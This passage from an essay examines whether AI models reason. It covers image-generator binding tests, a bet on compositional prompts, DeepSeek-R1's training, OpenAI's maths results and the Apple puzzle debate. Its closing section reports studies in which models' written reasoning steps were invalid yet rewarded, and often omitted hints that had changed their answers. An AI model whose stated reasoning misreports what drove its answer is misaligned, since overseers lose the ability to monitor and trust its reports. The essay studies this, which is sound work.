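Underwood distinguishes merging concepts from reasoning. He calls DALL·E good at "fusing and extrapolating abstractions" but accepts that it only learns complex, general patterns of association between symbols. He contrasts this with a chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach bananas. The chimpanzee has a goal and makes a plan, which he considers more like human reasoning than anything a language model does by itself. He wrote this in February 2021, about models that didn't yet write out their working. He also thought that comparing them with individual intelligence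 missed what was interesting about them. Combining patterns from a whole culture can be valuable even if nobody would call it reasoning.

### From pictures to text

Most language models in 2021 trained on text alone. Even if the armchair shows that DALL·E had a concept of a chair, training on pictures may have made this possible. *Tell Me a Picture* cites Sutskever's view that people understand concepts through images as well as words.

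Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps the undersea cable through which two stranded islanders exchange messages. It learns which messages tend to follow which and can pass for one of the islanders in small talk. Then the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. DALL·E is more like an octopus that also intercepts photographs, although it receives them as codes.

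At a New York University debate on 24 March 2023, LeCun and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake argued that language models need sensory grounding, meaning some connection between their words and perception. Pavlick and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that they don't. DALL·E helps show that LeCun's objection about grounding is separate from his objection to autoregression. If the problem is a lack of perception, developers can add image tokens and still have the model predict the next token.

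In the slides for his talk *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023), Chalmers begins with a human case, the floating man of the 11th-century philosopher Ibn Sina. The man comes into existence fully formed but suspended in space, and he can't see, hear or feel anything, including his own limbs. Ibn Sina held that this man would still affirm his own existence. Others add that he could think about mathematics and form hypotheses about the outside world. If so, some thinking doesn't require senses. The man couldn't fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle, and Chalmers expects a model without sensory input to have similar gaps.

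Chalmers notes that before large language models, people would have expected models with images to do better than text-only models at reasoning tasks both can attempt. By 2023, adding images sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all. He counts this as some evidence against the view that cognition requires sensation. The evidence is fairly weak, because people who could see wrote the text, and it describes much of what they saw.

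When asked whether the models understand, Chalmers answered "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He prefers to distinguish between a system that "b-understands", which behaves as if it understood, and one that "e-understands", which has the experience of understanding. He thought that current models might b-understand but not e-understand, and that any further dispute is about words. The argument from the armchair picture can only concern behaviour and the representations behind it, since a picture isn't evidence of an experience.

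Pavlick has tested how much a language model can learn about colour from text, which seems a hard subject for anything that can't see. She told Quanta Magazine that her group gave a model the numerical codes that computers use for red and blue and asked for the code for purple. Because the model could have memorised these codes from the internet, the researchers then shifted every colour, pairing the word "yellow" with the code for green, for example, and asked for other colours under the new scheme. The model performed well, which suggests that it had learned how colours relate to one another and could apply those relations to unfamiliar numbers. Pavlick argues that these relations are what matters for grounding, because the pairing of a name with a colour is arbitrary. A text-only model may know in the same sense that chairs have backs and avocados have pits. Seeing that the pit would make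 a good cushion for the back depends on how they look, and Chalmers expects understanding from text alone to be limited there.

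## Whether image generators put the parts in the right places

The prompt "a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid on the right" is a much harder test of binding than an avocado armchair. Three colours can go on three shapes in six ways, and the shapes can take the three places (on top, underneath and to the right) in another six. That makes 36 possible scenes, only one of which matches the prompt. A generator that used every colour, shape and place but ignored word order would succeed less than 3% of the time.

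The blogger Scott Alexander gave this prompt, with a green table added underneath, to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's April 2022 successor to DALL·E. Alexander reported in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that most of the shapes and colours appeared in the pictures, and that the sphere was on the cube more often than chance would predict, but that the model couldn't put everything where it belonged.

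### Spoons, cups and iguanas

*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) tested the model on fourteen captions written to probe suspected weaknesses, with ten pictures for each. Five captions produced at least one picture that was right in every respect, but none produced ten such pictures. One caption described a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumps over it. Every picture had a donkey, a cat, a rope and a creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. Another described paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. DALL·E 2 drew pizzas and coins, and most of the pizzas were small, but no coin was as big as a pizza.

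When a caption named two or three objects, DALL·E 2 almost always drew all of them. A property from the caption usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though not necessarily on the right object. A lack of general knowledge doesn't explain these errors. For a January scene in New England, the model correctly drew a maple tree without leaves, but the caption also specified a man standing in the tree's shadow, and none of the ten pictures showed that.

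These captions were deliberately difficult. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) measured how often DALL·E 2 failed at simple ones. They tested eight physical relations, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven that involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation, they drew five pairs at random from a list of six objects and six agents, which gave 75 captions like "a box on a knife". They took the first 18 pictures for each caption, without selecting the best, and 169 people marked the ones that matched.

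On average, people accepted 22.2% of the pictures, with 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for those with an agent. "Touching" had the highest average, at 42%, but its rates ranged from 87% for a child touching a bowl to 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. A model that had learned touching as a relation between any two things should do about equally well on both. DALL·E 2 also drew a spoon in a cup easily but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman conclude that its successes probably came from many training pictures of spoons in cups and not from a grasp of "in" or "on".

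The random pairing produced some odd scenes, and nobody asked human artists to draw them, so we don't know how a competent artist would have scored. On the other hand, Conwell and Ullman suspect that the people judging the images were sometimes generous. A picture of one robot touching another can pass for "helping" if the viewer has just read that word.

### A vector without word order

Unlike its predecessor, DALL·E 2 wasn't an autoregressive transformer, so its failures are weak evidence about such models. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe its two stages. One network turns the caption into the kind of vector that CLIP would assign to a matching picture, and a diffusion model then generates a picture from this vector. The researchers tried both autoregressive and diffusion networks for the first stage,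 and the diffusion network did better.

They also found that DALL·E 2 was worse at binding than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that draws from the caption without a CLIP vector. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL·E 2 had more trouble making each cube the right colour. Both systems use diffusion, so the CLIP vector is probably the cause. When the researchers turned a picture into a CLIP vector and had the diffusion model redraw it, the colours of the objects were often swapped. DALL·E 2 could also read the caption directly. The researchers had kept this feature partly in the hope that it would help with binding, but it helped very little.

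CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which rarely requires using word order, because few batches contain both a dog chasing a ball and a ball chasing a dog. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reports that CLIP was right 56% of the time on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, not far above guessing. The models in the study also had little or no preference for a correct sentence over one with its words shuffled. A "bag of words" is a list of the words in a text without their order. The paper suggests that CLIP's insensitivity to order may explain Conwell and Ullman's results.

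A later study, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), found that CLIP behaves like a bag of words only when it compares a text with a picture, not within either one. The vector for a picture may therefore record which shape is red, even though CLIP can't reliably match this with the caption. The fault would then lie in how CLIP links words to pictures, and still not in next-token prediction. This fault persists wherever developers use CLIP to read captions, and *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) lists it among the limitations of its method.

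None of this shows that autoregressive models do better. The first DALL·E processed its captions token by token, with no CLIP vector in between, and OpenAI admitted that it also mixed up colours. A fair comparison needs an autoregressive model from the same period as DALL·E 2.

### Parti

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Parti, an autoregressive image generator that Google announced in June 2022. Parti is built much like the first DALL·E and uses the same number of tokens per picture, but it adds a separate network for reading the caption, which the researchers trained partly on ordinary text beforehand, and a final network that enlarges the picture.

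The team trained four versions with between 350 million and 20 billion weights, and found that larger versions made better pictures that fitted their captions more closely. A standard measure called FID compares a set of generated pictures with real photographs, and lower scores are better. On captions from MS-COCO, Parti scored 7.23. Ramesh and Dhariwal's paper gives 10.39 for DALL·E 2 and about 28 for the first DALL·E. But FID measures realism and variety, so a photorealistic blue sphere on a red cube can score well even if the caption asked for the colours the other way round. Finding out whether Parti was better at binding required giving it and competing diffusion models the same difficult prompts, which happened a few months later because of a bet.

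### A hundred dollars on a llama's tail

Alexander wrote in June 2022 that DALL·E 2's mistakes weren't inherent to AI art and that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of them. A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought the main problem was that such systems couldn't understand meaning "in ways requiring an actual internal world model", and that truly solving it was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI.

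They bet $100 on five prompts, each with a detail that is easy to attach to the wrong thing:

| Style | Scene | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Stained glass | A woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder | The raven has a key in its mouth |
| Oil painting | A man in a factory looking at a cat | The cat wears a top hat |
| Digital art | A child riding a llama through a desert | The llama has a bell on its tail |
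| 3D render | An astronaut in space holding a fox | The fox wears lipstick |
| Pixel art | A farmer in a cathedral holding a basketball | The ball is red |

On 1 June 2025, they would use the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, to make ten pictures for each of these prompts. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced a picture that was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements. Robots could stand in for people, because some generators refused to draw people at the time.

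| Date | System | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1/5 | Edwin Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2/5 | Edwin Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Alexander declared victory after only three months. He judged that Imagen, Google's diffusion model, had got three prompts right and Parti, an autoregressive model, two. Parti also got a third right, but in its eleventh picture, and only the first ten counted. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both diffusion models, got none right. Parti therefore scored between the diffusion models, which suggests that the order of generation mattered less than other differences between the systems.

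Alexander's readers objected that he had been too lenient. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff judge Imagen's pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, the robot farmer and the cathedral were unconvincing, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim, as he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

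Many people still expected Alexander to win soon. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters answered the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), and their combined estimate was a 90% chance that one would. No model won that year. In January 2024 Chen judged that DALL·E 3 had got the cat and the farmer right, but the bell was still missing from the tail and the key from the raven's mouth. In one picture the fox wore lipstick, but the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox.

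The bet was easier to win than it looks. A generator that gets each scene right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and so about a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. But GPT-4o didn't need the extra attempts, since Alexander reports that it got all five scenes right on the first try. A generator with a 55% success rate would do that only about one time in twenty.

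The result refutes the expectation that these prompts would stay out of reach until general AI arrived, unless GPT-4o counts as general AI. It is less informative about world models. Alexander takes it as support for his view that real understanding is the matching of very deep patterns. Someone on Vitor's side could reply that GPT-4o succeeded because it had acquired a world model. The judges saw only pictures, and distinguishing between these explanations would require looking inside the network.

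Alexander also tried a harder prompt, in which a fox wearing lipstick holds a red basketball under its arm and reads a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven with a key in its mouth sits on its shoulder. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. He compares the model to a person who hears long instructions once and has to remember them all. He expects models to overcome this problem by drawing one part at a time and checking the prompt in between.

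### How GPT-4o draws

OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o on 25 March 2025. In an addendum to the model's safety documentation, OpenAI (2025) describes it as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT" and contrasts it with DALL·E, which it calls a diffusion model. DALL·E 2 and 3 are diffusion models, but the first DALL·E, which produced the avocado armchair, was autoregressive like GPT-4o.

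GPT-4o may still use diffusion to generate images. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) includes a sample picture of a whiteboard with the diagram "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". The wording came from the picture's prompt, so it may hint at the design but isn't a technical description. The newsletter Interconnects reports a similar guess, that the transformer generates patches from the top left to the bottom right and a diffusion model then works from this rough version. Heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o* notes a similarity to Parti but stresses that its analysis rests on assumptions and observations. If these guesses are right, the autoregressive part probably determines whether the bell goes on the llama's tail, and the diffusion part makes it look like metal.

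According to OpenAI, other systems have difficulty with more than about five to eight objects, while GPT-4o can handle 10 to 20 and binds them more tightly to their traits and relations. The announcement shows this with a grid of 16 objects, including a blue star, a red triangle and an orange cat in a black baseball cap. The picture is the best of five. A grid is also easier than a scene with 16 objects, because each object has its own square and doesn't have to interact with the others.

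Even so, GPT-4o is the best evidence that an autoregressive image generator can bind well. It isn't evidence that generating tokens in order makes binding work, because GPT-4o also differs from DALL·E 2 in the language model that reads the prompt, in its training data and in its training after the first stage. Any of these could account for the gain. Alexander guessed in 2022 that the language model would be the deciding factor. GPT-4o fits that guess, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it by changing one difference at a time.

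### Marcus replies

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that success on five prompts amounts to mastering compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a company could have produced extra examples to handle these particular scenes.

To show that the problem remained, Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with five figures in a fixed order: a person missing an arm, a dog with an extra leg, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Within an hour, he had half a dozen clear counterexamples. He predicted that such examples would still be easy to find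 at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in large language models.

Marcus's worry about known prompts is reasonable, but memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DALL·E 3 failed three of the prompts after they had been public for more than a year, so publication alone wasn't enough for a model to get them right. Marcus also reports that GPT-4o succeeded on a different prompt, correctly drawing a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt combines two colours, two objects and a relation between them.

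The stage prompt also combines several difficulties. Putting five characters in order tests binding. Drawing a dog with five legs requires the model to count and to depart from nearly every dog in its training data. The mistakes Marcus describes in the first attempt are all of this second kind, since an arm, a head and a wheel differ from what he specified. They are failures to follow the caption, but they don't show that GPT-4o confused who was carrying what.

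His forecast will also be hard to score, because anyone who searches long enough will find a mistake if the generator makes any. The forecast is informative only with a definition of "easy", such as the number of new prompts of a fixed kind that a tester needs before the first failure. Tests that use many unpublished or randomly assembled captions come closer to providing the evidence Marcus wants about a general ability.

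### Reversed and random captions

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, repeated Conwell and Ullman's test with DALL·E 3, after rewording 25 of the 75 captions because of content rules. People accepted its pictures more often than DALL·E 2's for every relation tested. For "in", "on" and "near", acceptance rose from less than 40% to more than 80%.

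Fu and colleagues then reversed the roles in 30 captions, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Scores fell significantly, with large drops for "on", "in" and "chasing". Scores barely changed for "near" and "touching", where reversing the roles doesn't change the meaning. DALL·E 3 also did poorly on most captions with two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

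Fu and colleagues tested whether unusual scenes were the problem by using a version of GPT-3 to calculate how probable each caption was as text. More probable captions tended to get better pictures, but the correlation was only 0.09, far too weak to explain the results by itself. A caption's probability is only a rough measure of how often the scene appears in training pictures, so frequency itself might matter more.

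GenEval, a widely used benchmark, assembles its captions at random. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes it as 553 prompts for six tasks, with templates that a program fills with random objects, colours, numbers and positions. A model draws four pictures per prompt. A table in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) includes these scores:

| System | Both objects present | Correct position | Correct colour on each of two objects |
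|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 (High) | 92% | 75% | 61% |
| Qwen-Image | 92% | 76% | 77% |
| Nucleus-Image | 95% | 85% | 71% |

OpenAI offers GPT-4o's image generation to developers as GPT Image 1. All three systems score far higher on position than two older systems in the same paper, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (34%) and FLUX.1 Dev (22%). But the three are much better at including two objects than at giving each its own colour. Marcus and colleagues saw the same gap in DALL·E 2, where it was larger. GPT Image 1, which is autoregressive, scores lowest of the three on colours, so autoregression evidently doesn't guarantee good binding.

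Even a model that scores high on single relations can make many mistakes in larger scenes. If it places each pair of objects correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five relations in a scene right only 44% of the time. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) still lists missing objects, wrongly attached properties, unreliable counting and broken spatial relations as problems of strong generators. Researchers have begun to use a harder version of the benchmark, GenEval 2, which *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes as better suited to modern models.

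Comparisons between systems need care because the grading method can matter as much as the model. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) gives results from T2I-CoReBench, which includes captions with several relations. On these, the official leaderboard lists GPT Image 1 at 72.7 out of 100, Google's Nano Banana at 72.6 and Qwen-Image at 65.6. The paper's own system, which builds on Qwen-Image, scores 87.7. Plain Qwen-Image scored 80.0 in the paper's own evaluation, so about two-thirds of the 22-point gap between the new system and Qwen-Image's leaderboard score came from differences in the evaluation.

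Both autoregressive and diffusion models have become much better at binding since 2022, which rules out one explanation of DALL·E 2's failures, that neural networks trained on captioned pictures can't learn to bind at all. But putting a hat on the right cat takes few dependent steps, so, as with the armchair, success at it has little bearing on the limits of a single forward pass.

Captions can require longer chains. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) tests models on prompts in which A is to the left of B and B is above C, or in which two of four balloons are red and these two aren't next to each other. In the first kind, C's position depends on B's, which depends on A's. PlanGen, an earlier system that plans its layouts, scored only 25.43 on these prompts. *Think, Plan, Paint* reports that its own model, ATLAS, which also plans a layout before it paints, does much better.

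## What language models now do when they write out their steps

Image prompts rarely need a long chain of dependent steps, so most of the evidence about reasoning has to come from text. Since late 2024, developers have trained language models to write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. Most leading companies publish little about how they do this. The main exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 along with an account of its training.

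### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score what the model writes, rather than the worked solution for every problem that teacher forcing requires. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary language model and was given no human-written reasoning at this stage. A program compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code, and rewarded correct results. The model also earned a reward for putting its working and answer in the required format.

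For each question, the model writes a group of answers, each with its own working. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the training method (GRPO) calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

It then makes every token in an answer more likely if that answer's A is positive, and less likely if A is negative. Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. A is then 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. A false start followed by a correction becomes more likely if it tends to lead to right answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to more than 70% during training. Its working also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had shown it longer solutions.

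This training removes one reason to expect errors to compound. Unlike a network trained by teacher forcing, R1-Zero was trained on its own text and rewarded when it recovered from a mistake. But if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. R1-Zero could improve because the original model already solved about one contest problem in six. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that, with hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. This suggests that much of the gain came from making rare successes common, which is still a large gain for anyone who wants a right answer on the first attempt.

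R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers made the final R1 by starting with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking, then applying reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language. They next trained the model on a selection of its own best answers, mixed with other writing, and finished with a round of training aimed partly at helpfulness. So R1 sounds like a person thinking aloud partly because the developers chose examples for that quality.

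### New problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year, which makes memorised answers unlikely. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of them under competition conditions and scored 35 points out of 42, according to The Decoder. Three former medallists graded the proofs. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called the model "a next-word prediction machine" and said it had used no tools. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem. OpenAI's researchers described this to Scientific American as progress in reducing how often models make things up.

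FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it in September 2026. OpenAI funded the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that the company had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. The earlier GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had kept back, whereas memorisation would produce the opposite pattern. A score of 98% also means that Astra failed hardly any of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Epoch's test also lets models run Python programs, so the score reflects what a model can do with code as well as written steps.

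The same model did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, using the proof language Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). Bloom had selected the problems for difficulty as well as interest, and human mathematicians hadn't solved them either, so the low score isn't evidence that the system can't reason. It does show how much a model's score depends on the choice of problems.

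### A game with and without its notes

ARC-AGI-3 tests something less like schoolwork. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two set-ups, on games that aren't public:

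| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test program discarded the model's private working after every action, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the working and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of the previous amount.

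In the whiteboard comparison, the test program wiped much of the board after every move. Astra's notes in the standard set-up look much like the rows of the cups table. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the time, the player's position and what the player is carrying. The bottom row of the table of scores is harder to explain, because OpenAI's set-up still raises the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little private working to keep. ARC Prize can't inspect the state that OpenAI's system preserves, so it can't tell from the scores which feature made the difference.

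TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which is misleading because the two scores came from different set-ups. In the standard set-up, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Within this format, the 99.9% is good evidence of reliability. In OpenAI's set-up, Astra at maximum effort also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. An existing system's success implies that suitable weights exist and that training found them. That holds only for games of roughly this size, so it doesn't bear on the theorems about a single forward pass. ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

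### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI says nearly all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to the Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

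One 199-page manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the function's "nontrivial" zeros have a real part of 1/2. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. The proof has a Lean version whose statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error in what Lean checked. The manuscript was one of the exceptions to OpenAI's usual procedure, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited the text for readability.

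Most of the collection has weaker support, because only about 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), or about a third, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. Human mathematicians also make mistakes. Quanta Magazine reports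 that a company translating one famous theorem into Lean found 96 mistakes, all minor, in 47 published papers.

Lean's checker confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement in the paper. In September the same OpenAI model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the model's Lean code didn't correspond to its written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but a different one. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

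Judged by output, a correct proof of an open problem is about as clear a case of reasoning as there is, since the problem is new and every step has to hold. Critics can still say that the ideas are old. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results joined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. The co-author of the later paper called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The model that drew the avocado armchair also combined familiar parts, but a proof leaves less room for error, because a single false step invalidates it, while a picture of an armchair is still recognizable with a few squares misplaced.

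The manuscripts are much weaker evidence of reliability. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups of results amount to a success rate of roughly 9%, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures. An earlier trial showed that failures can be hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI considered at least five of them likely to be correct, but had to abandon another in which it had been confident. A model that proves hard theorems but also produces convincing false proofs is useful mainly to people who can check its work.

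### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known case against these models is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They compared models that write out long working, such as DeepSeek's R1, with models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3, on four puzzles that they could gradually enlarge: the Towers of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

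On the easiest puzzles, the models that didn't write out their steps did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, writing out the steps helped. On the hardest, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Towers of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped. The paper concludes that writing out the steps delays the collapse in accuracy, but that the models still meet "the same fundamental limitations".

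Alex Lawsen replied within days in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited Claude Opus with doing most of the writing. He points out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models as failing for not solving an impossible puzzle. He also argues that models stopped writing out the Towers of Hanoi moves because the list was too long, and that they could write a short program to produce it.

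The argument about length is weaker. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, and the models had room for 64,000. Space becomes a problem only if the working is several times as long as the solution. Unreliability is a more likely explanation, because a model must average less than one error per 1,500 moves or so to finish the list correctly half the time. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves avoids the long execution, but the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

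Neither explanation accounts for one of the Apple team's comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle. If so, its method was less general than its success with the disks suggested. *Faith and Fate* found a similar lack of generality in its multiplication experiments.

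These results describe how models from early 2025 performed. They aren't evidence that no transformer could solve the puzzles, since a transformer with enough room to write can imitate the ordinary programs that solve them. The collapse isn't inherent to next-token prediction either, because MAKER later solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi with an autoregressive model. The experiments therefore don't support the word "fundamental".

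### Do the steps produce the answer?

Another objection is that a correct answer doesn't show that the written steps are valid. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used rewards the final answer and the format, so a chain of thought can earn the full reward even if its steps are invalid.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer by cutting them short or inserting a mistake. This often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely did on others, where the model had probably settled on its answer without needing the steps. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether the steps disclose what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned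 it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, leads a group that goes further. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the group trained small transformers to write out the steps of a search algorithm and then give a path through a maze. Models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps but still gave a correct path. The group then trained models on mazes paired with unrelated steps, taken from other mazes. These models did about as well, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. In *Position* (2025), the group argues that researchers should stop describing the tokens in such steps as thoughts. It also points out that companies show users only a summary of these tokens, so a readable summary isn't evidence that the tokens themselves were readable.

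The experiment shows that intermediate tokens can help without meaning what they appear to mean, but not that they never carry information. According to the theorems about a single pass, writing a row of identical dots gives a transformer more positions to work with in parallel but adds no depth, because a simple program could have written the dots in advance. If a model can follow the five cups through lists too long for any single pass of its network, but only when it can write, its tokens must pass results from one step to the next. The same goes for the adding task of Sinha and colleagues, where models could handle far longer lists once they wrote out their working. The mazes may have been small enough for the networks to solve without the written search.

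The tokens can carry information that differs from their English meaning. Levy and colleagues therefore distinguish the "reasoning tokens", which the network uses, from the "reasoning text", which a person reads in them. A critic can accept this distinction and still ask why models with such powerful written steps make simple mistakes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), which describes itself as the first comprehensive survey of the subject, distinguishes failures that stem from the architecture, failures confined to one field, and failures where a small change in wording changes the answer. Højer's test checks for the last kind. The survey explicitly leaves open whether models reason as people do, and a list of failures couldn't settle that, since a long list could be compiled for people too.

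### Looking inside

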